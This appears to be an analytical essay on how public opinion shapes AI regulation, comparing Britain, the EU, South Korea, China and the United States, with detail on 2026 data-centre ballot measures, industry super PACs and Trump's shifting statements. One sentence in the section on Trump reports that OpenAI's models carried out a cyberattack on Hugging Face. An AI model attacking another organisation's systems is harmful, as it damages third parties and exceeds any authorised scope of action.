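Most people in almost every country want AI regulated, but governments have responded very differently. Britain, one of the more worried countries, has no general AI law, while South Korea, one of the least worried, does. Political scientists have several explanations of how public opinion affects policy, and three of them imply different strategies for getting safety rules that last.

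### Three accounts of opinion and policy

*The thermostat.* A thermostat calls for heat only while the room is colder than its setting. Christopher Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, argued that public demand for policy works the same way:

demand for more = preferred level − present level

Wlezien tested the idea on American government spending. After the government spent more on defence, for example, fewer people told pollsters it should spend more.

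Suppose a voter wants AI rules at strictness 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the current rules are at 3. Her demand for more regulation is 4. If a new law raises the rules to 6, her demand falls to 1, though she hasn't changed her mind. If no law passes but she becomes less afraid and now prefers rules at 4, her demand also falls to 1. A poll asking whether there should be "more" regulation would record the same fall in both cases. Yet if the government repealed the law in the first case, she would object much more than she does to the same rules in the second. Pollsters could tell the two cases apart by asking about a fixed rule, such as whether companies must test their models before release.

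Public opinion can respond to policy like a thermostat only if people notice what the government does. Voters who have never heard of a law will keep asking for one, and a weak law with an impressive name may satisfy people as well as a strong one.

Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described an attention cycle in which Americans take up a problem and then drop it. A dramatic event alarms the public, which at first expects a quick solution. People then learn what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. They get discouraged or bored, and another problem draws their attention. Downs thought this happens most easily when a problem directly hurts only a minority. He also thought agencies founded during the alarm usually outlive it.

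AI fits parts of this description, since many people use chatbots and few live next to a data centre. American concern hasn't faded in the three years since it jumped in 2023, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Downs. His account is about attention, and people can stay concerned about something they rarely think about.

*Quiet politics.* In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, because few voters cared and politicians relied on the managers' expertise. When an issue became prominent, politicians had a reason to please voters instead, and the managers' advantage shrank. Much of AI law, such as the rules on which systems count as high-risk, is as technical as takeover law.

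### Countries where worry and law do not match

Worry alone does not produce laws, as the order of the countries in this table shows. The concern figures come from Pew's 2025 survey, which did not cover China.

| | Mainly concerned about AI | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | No general federal law, some state laws |
| Britain | 39% | No general law |
| European Union | 29% in Germany, 50% in Italy | General law passed in 2024, high-risk duties postponed in 2026 |
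| South Korea | 16% | General law in force since January 2026 |
| China | 40% nervous, 83% excited (Ipsos) | State-led rules for particular kinds of AI |

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, less than two weeks after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol, when few voters were likely to be following technology policy. The act both promotes and regulates the AI industry. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with certain AI systems and must manage the risks of the most powerful models. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government said it would not impose fines in the first year. Such small penalties gave business little reason to fight the law. Because the law never depended on public fear, it can last without it, but few voters would notice if a later government weakened it.

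The EU's law did not begin with public alarm either, since the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The act's strictest duties for companies apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. Most of these duties were to start in August 2026, but an amendment that year moved the date to December 2027.

Quiet politics explains the delay better than the thermostat does. Dozens of European chief executives had publicly asked for a pause in 2025, and the Commission argued that companies could not comply until technical standards were ready. Few people would miss the delayed duties, because they had not yet started to protect anyone. The thermostat could explain the delay if Europeans had felt satisfied and stopped asking for rules, but there is little sign of that. Germans became less excited about AI between 2025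 and 2026, and in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment they put safety ahead of innovation by one of the widest margins.

The Chinese public is optimistic about AI, and China has a good deal of AI regulation. In *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper 环球时报 (Global Times), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University describes a fairly complete regulatory system, with separate rules for humanlike AI and for AI agents. Xiao contrasts it with American companies' argument that regulation slows innovation. The newspaper would be unlikely to print a harsher judgement of China's rules, but the broad description is right.

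Chinese participants in the conjoint experiment preferred national rules made by the government, which is roughly what they have, yet they also agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation. If that question measured demand for *more* rules, the thermostatic model would predict a low score in China, which already has many. More likely it measures how much regulation people want in total, and people may come to prefer the kind of government they know.

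### Britain's reasons for not legislating

Britons have become more sceptical of AI while their government has hesitated. In Ipsos surveys, the share who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026. In the 2026 survey, 49% did not think AI's potential benefits to society justified its harm to the environment.

Ministers have given several reasons for not passing a general law. At the Labour Party conference in autumn 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train the most advanced language models. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that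 a technology lawyer thought Narayan had overstated copyright law. Developers may train on licensed material, and those who copy without permission risk a lawsuit, which is different from a ban.

The government also argues that Britain is too small to act alone. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC in December that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*). The risk is real because Britain has no general-purpose model of its own, but its size is uncertain. Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Britain's rate was already more than half the EU's, even though Britain doesn't have the EU's law.

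Meanwhile, the government was seeking some of the same powers less visibly. In October it added a clause to a cyber security bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. Smith (2026) objects in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause arrived at the last stage for amendments, leaving perhaps one day for debate. Officials took advantage of the lack of public attention, whereas Culpepper's theory would lead us to expect business to win in those conditions. Powers gained this way are easy to lose, because the companies affected will follow every later amendment while most voters won't.

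Britain legislated openly where the victims were easy to see. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the minister took credit for banning the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent (Narayan, 2026). On the largest risks, Narayan promised only to "legislate wherever necessary" and to work through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

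According to the same speech, Parliament passed laws to protect child workers before 1833, but they achieved little because nobody could enforce them until the government created a factory inspectorate, which began with four inspectors. Britain has something like an inspectorate for AI. It founded what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, when public concern was rising quickly, and the institute has more than a hundred technical experts. Downs would expect it to outlast the alarm of that year, and so far it has. But without a law behind it, the institute depends on companies agreeing to give it access.

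### American votes on data centres

The gap between public opinion and government policy is widest in the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg judge the US approach, which emphasises innovation, markets and national flexibility, the least consistent with what people want, including Americans.

Congress had done little about AI before the elections of November 2026. In June, two House members, one from each party, drafted a bill that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a weak one about AI's effect on household electricity costs.

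Local voters went much further. On 3 November, voters in ten states sided with limiting data centres on 40 of 41 local measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures against data centres, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. They defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed data centres, including four proposals to rezone land in Wilmington, Ohio. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments. Six local votes earlier in the year also favoured limits.

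These places are not a representative sample of the country. More than half of the measures, 21, were in Ohio, and a question usually reaches a local ballot because residents are already fighting over a project. Nine of the measures were also non-binding. The votes are still better evidence than any poll of how much the issue matters to people, because they had to organise, campaign and turn out rather than just answer a question.

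Their reasons were mostly local. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity bills, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasises utility costs and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers had fought such projects for years. So part of the coalition existed before most Americans had an opinion about AI. This fits Douglas and Wildavsky's idea that people raise more alarms in a country with many voluntary groups, since the groups here were ready to take up a new cause.

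The rules are about buildings, and none of the 41 measures concerned what companies may train or release. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would cover more than 50 acres, need more than 20 megawatts of power, or use more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. The same limits would apply to a data centre that stores bank records and one that trains an AI model. A company turned away by one town can also build in another.

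### Money in the midterms

The AI industry spent money on both sides of the campaign through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that these groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

One of the two rival networks, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has backing from Anthropic. It is a different organisation from the research firm that ran the 15-country poll. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans, which suggests that neither wants AI to become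 a party issue.

Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's law on the safety of powerful AI models and ran in the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or two fifths of everything the networks spent in primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's opponents of regulation still got a candidate who wanted rules, so we can't tell from the result how many votes the issue was worth.

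After that, Sledge found, the networks mostly avoided close contests. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, as anger over data centres and jobs grew. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

These defeats probably reflect a swing to the Democrats more than voters' views on AI. Democrats won both houses of Congress and gained at least 262 state legislative seats, so most Republicans in close races would probably have lost anyway. Stan notes that most Republicans backed by either network lost, including those whose backers wanted stricter rules. However, Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that opposition to data centres helped shape key races.

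Figures for the tech industry as a whole are even less informative about AI. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted nine losses in the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. About two thirds of the money came from cryptocurrency companies, which had their own quarrels with the candidates. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) explains that crypto groups also put money into races their candidates were certain to win, because this rewards loyal politicians and makes the groups' record look better.

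On Culpepper's account, the AI industry's failure in close races doesn't predict how it will do in Congress, because elections are the part of politics where the public pays the most attention and voters' anger matters most. Leading the Future spent much of its general election money on safe seats, and the members elected to them will be in office when committees draft AI bills that few voters read.

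### Trump's changing statements

On 14 September President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and compared people who warn about it to those who warn about climate change. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), he was responding to calls for oversight from the heads of AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman. In July, OpenAI's models had carried out a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face.

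Five days later Trump announced an "AI Force" and said he would name an AI czar, while still calling the fears a hoax (ABC News, *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'*, 2026). Before meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, on 24 September, he said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). In October he put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that includes the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

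Trump's tone was softer after the elections. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS in an interview reported on 9 November, and he was open to working on them with Democrats. But he did not want rules to put the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). Ten days later, at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries, he warned that robust regulations would "stifle" the AI industry, as Business Standard reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Xi called for cooperation on safety at the same summit, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

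Xiao, the Tsinghua academic, linked the softer tone to the elections and to Americans' opposition to data centres, and doubted that federal action would follow. The timing fits a politician who had just lost Congress. But the softer tone is weak evidence of a change in policy, because "guardrails" can mean almost anything, and light ones would be consistent with both the remark to American voters and the warning to foreign leaders.

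His argument about China did not change. In September he said China was the only one happy about the "conspiracy" against AI, and in November he cited China as his reason for limiting regulation. Campaigners for safety rules who cannot answer this argument will probably hear it again from later presidents.

Trump also offered nothing that would bind a successor. He began his second term by revoking President Biden's order on AI oversight, and the next president can dissolve the Super Intelligence Force just as easily. Downs's rule that institutions outlast the public alarm that created them applies best to those with their own statute and budget.

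### Which harms built coalitions

Electricity costs have influenced American politics more than any other worry about AI. They motivated many of the local votes and were the subject of the one measure Congress might have passed, and a Senate candidate gave her opponent a nickname based on data centres. People easily notice a higher monthly bill, and those paying it live near one another. Losing control of an advanced AI system would affect everyone, so no town has a particular reason to organise against it.

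A few signs suggest that concern about utility bills spreads to AI in general. In Jones's daily survey, respondents mentioned water and electricity more and more often as support for developing AI fell. Trump linked the two issues when he attacked an alleged conspiracy "against AI and Data Centers". Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen told Sledge that companies had underestimated how much the public hates both the data centres and AI systems that may take jobs "and maybe kill us all". He is describing one coalition with several fears, but he is a campaigner, and no survey yet shows that people who vote against a data centre become more willing to regulate dangerous models.

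Fears about jobs have led to more promises than rules. Narayan told British workers that the government would never leave them to bear the cost of change, but did not propose a law on it. Unusually, the heads of the leading AI companies have themselves asked for fears of catastrophe to be taken seriously. But they are awkward partners for opponents of data centres. Anthropic, for example, wants stronger safeguards but also needs a great deal of computing power to train its models.

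This coalition could break up if some of its members get what they want. Public demand for regulation probably falls separately for each harm as that harm is addressed. If data centre developers agree to pay for their own power and water, residents' demand for rules on utility bills will fall, while demand for testing dangerous models will stay the same and have fewer allies. Perry, Ohio, already requires developers who want certain tax breaks to give the town financial guarantees. Safety campaigners therefore have more to gain from joining their cause to the data centre dispute before it is settled, ideally in the same law. The risk is that the law would cover electricity in detail but be vague about preventing catastrophe.

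Party loyalty could also break it up. The local measures won in both Kansas and Maine, and Republicans and Democrats do not yet differ much in how worried they are. But if Republican voters come to see AI safety the way they see climate policy, a comparison Trump made, rules passed by one party would be at risk whenever the other took power.

The next fight over AI law in the United States is likely to be about a federal standard. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks the elections could bring a national standard and tougher oversight. Both sides in the industry's spending war could support a national standard, one because it might be stricter than most state laws and the other because it might replace the strictest of them with something weaker. Most voters would hear only that Congress had regulated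 AI, so their demand for more regulation would fall whether the standard was strict or weak.
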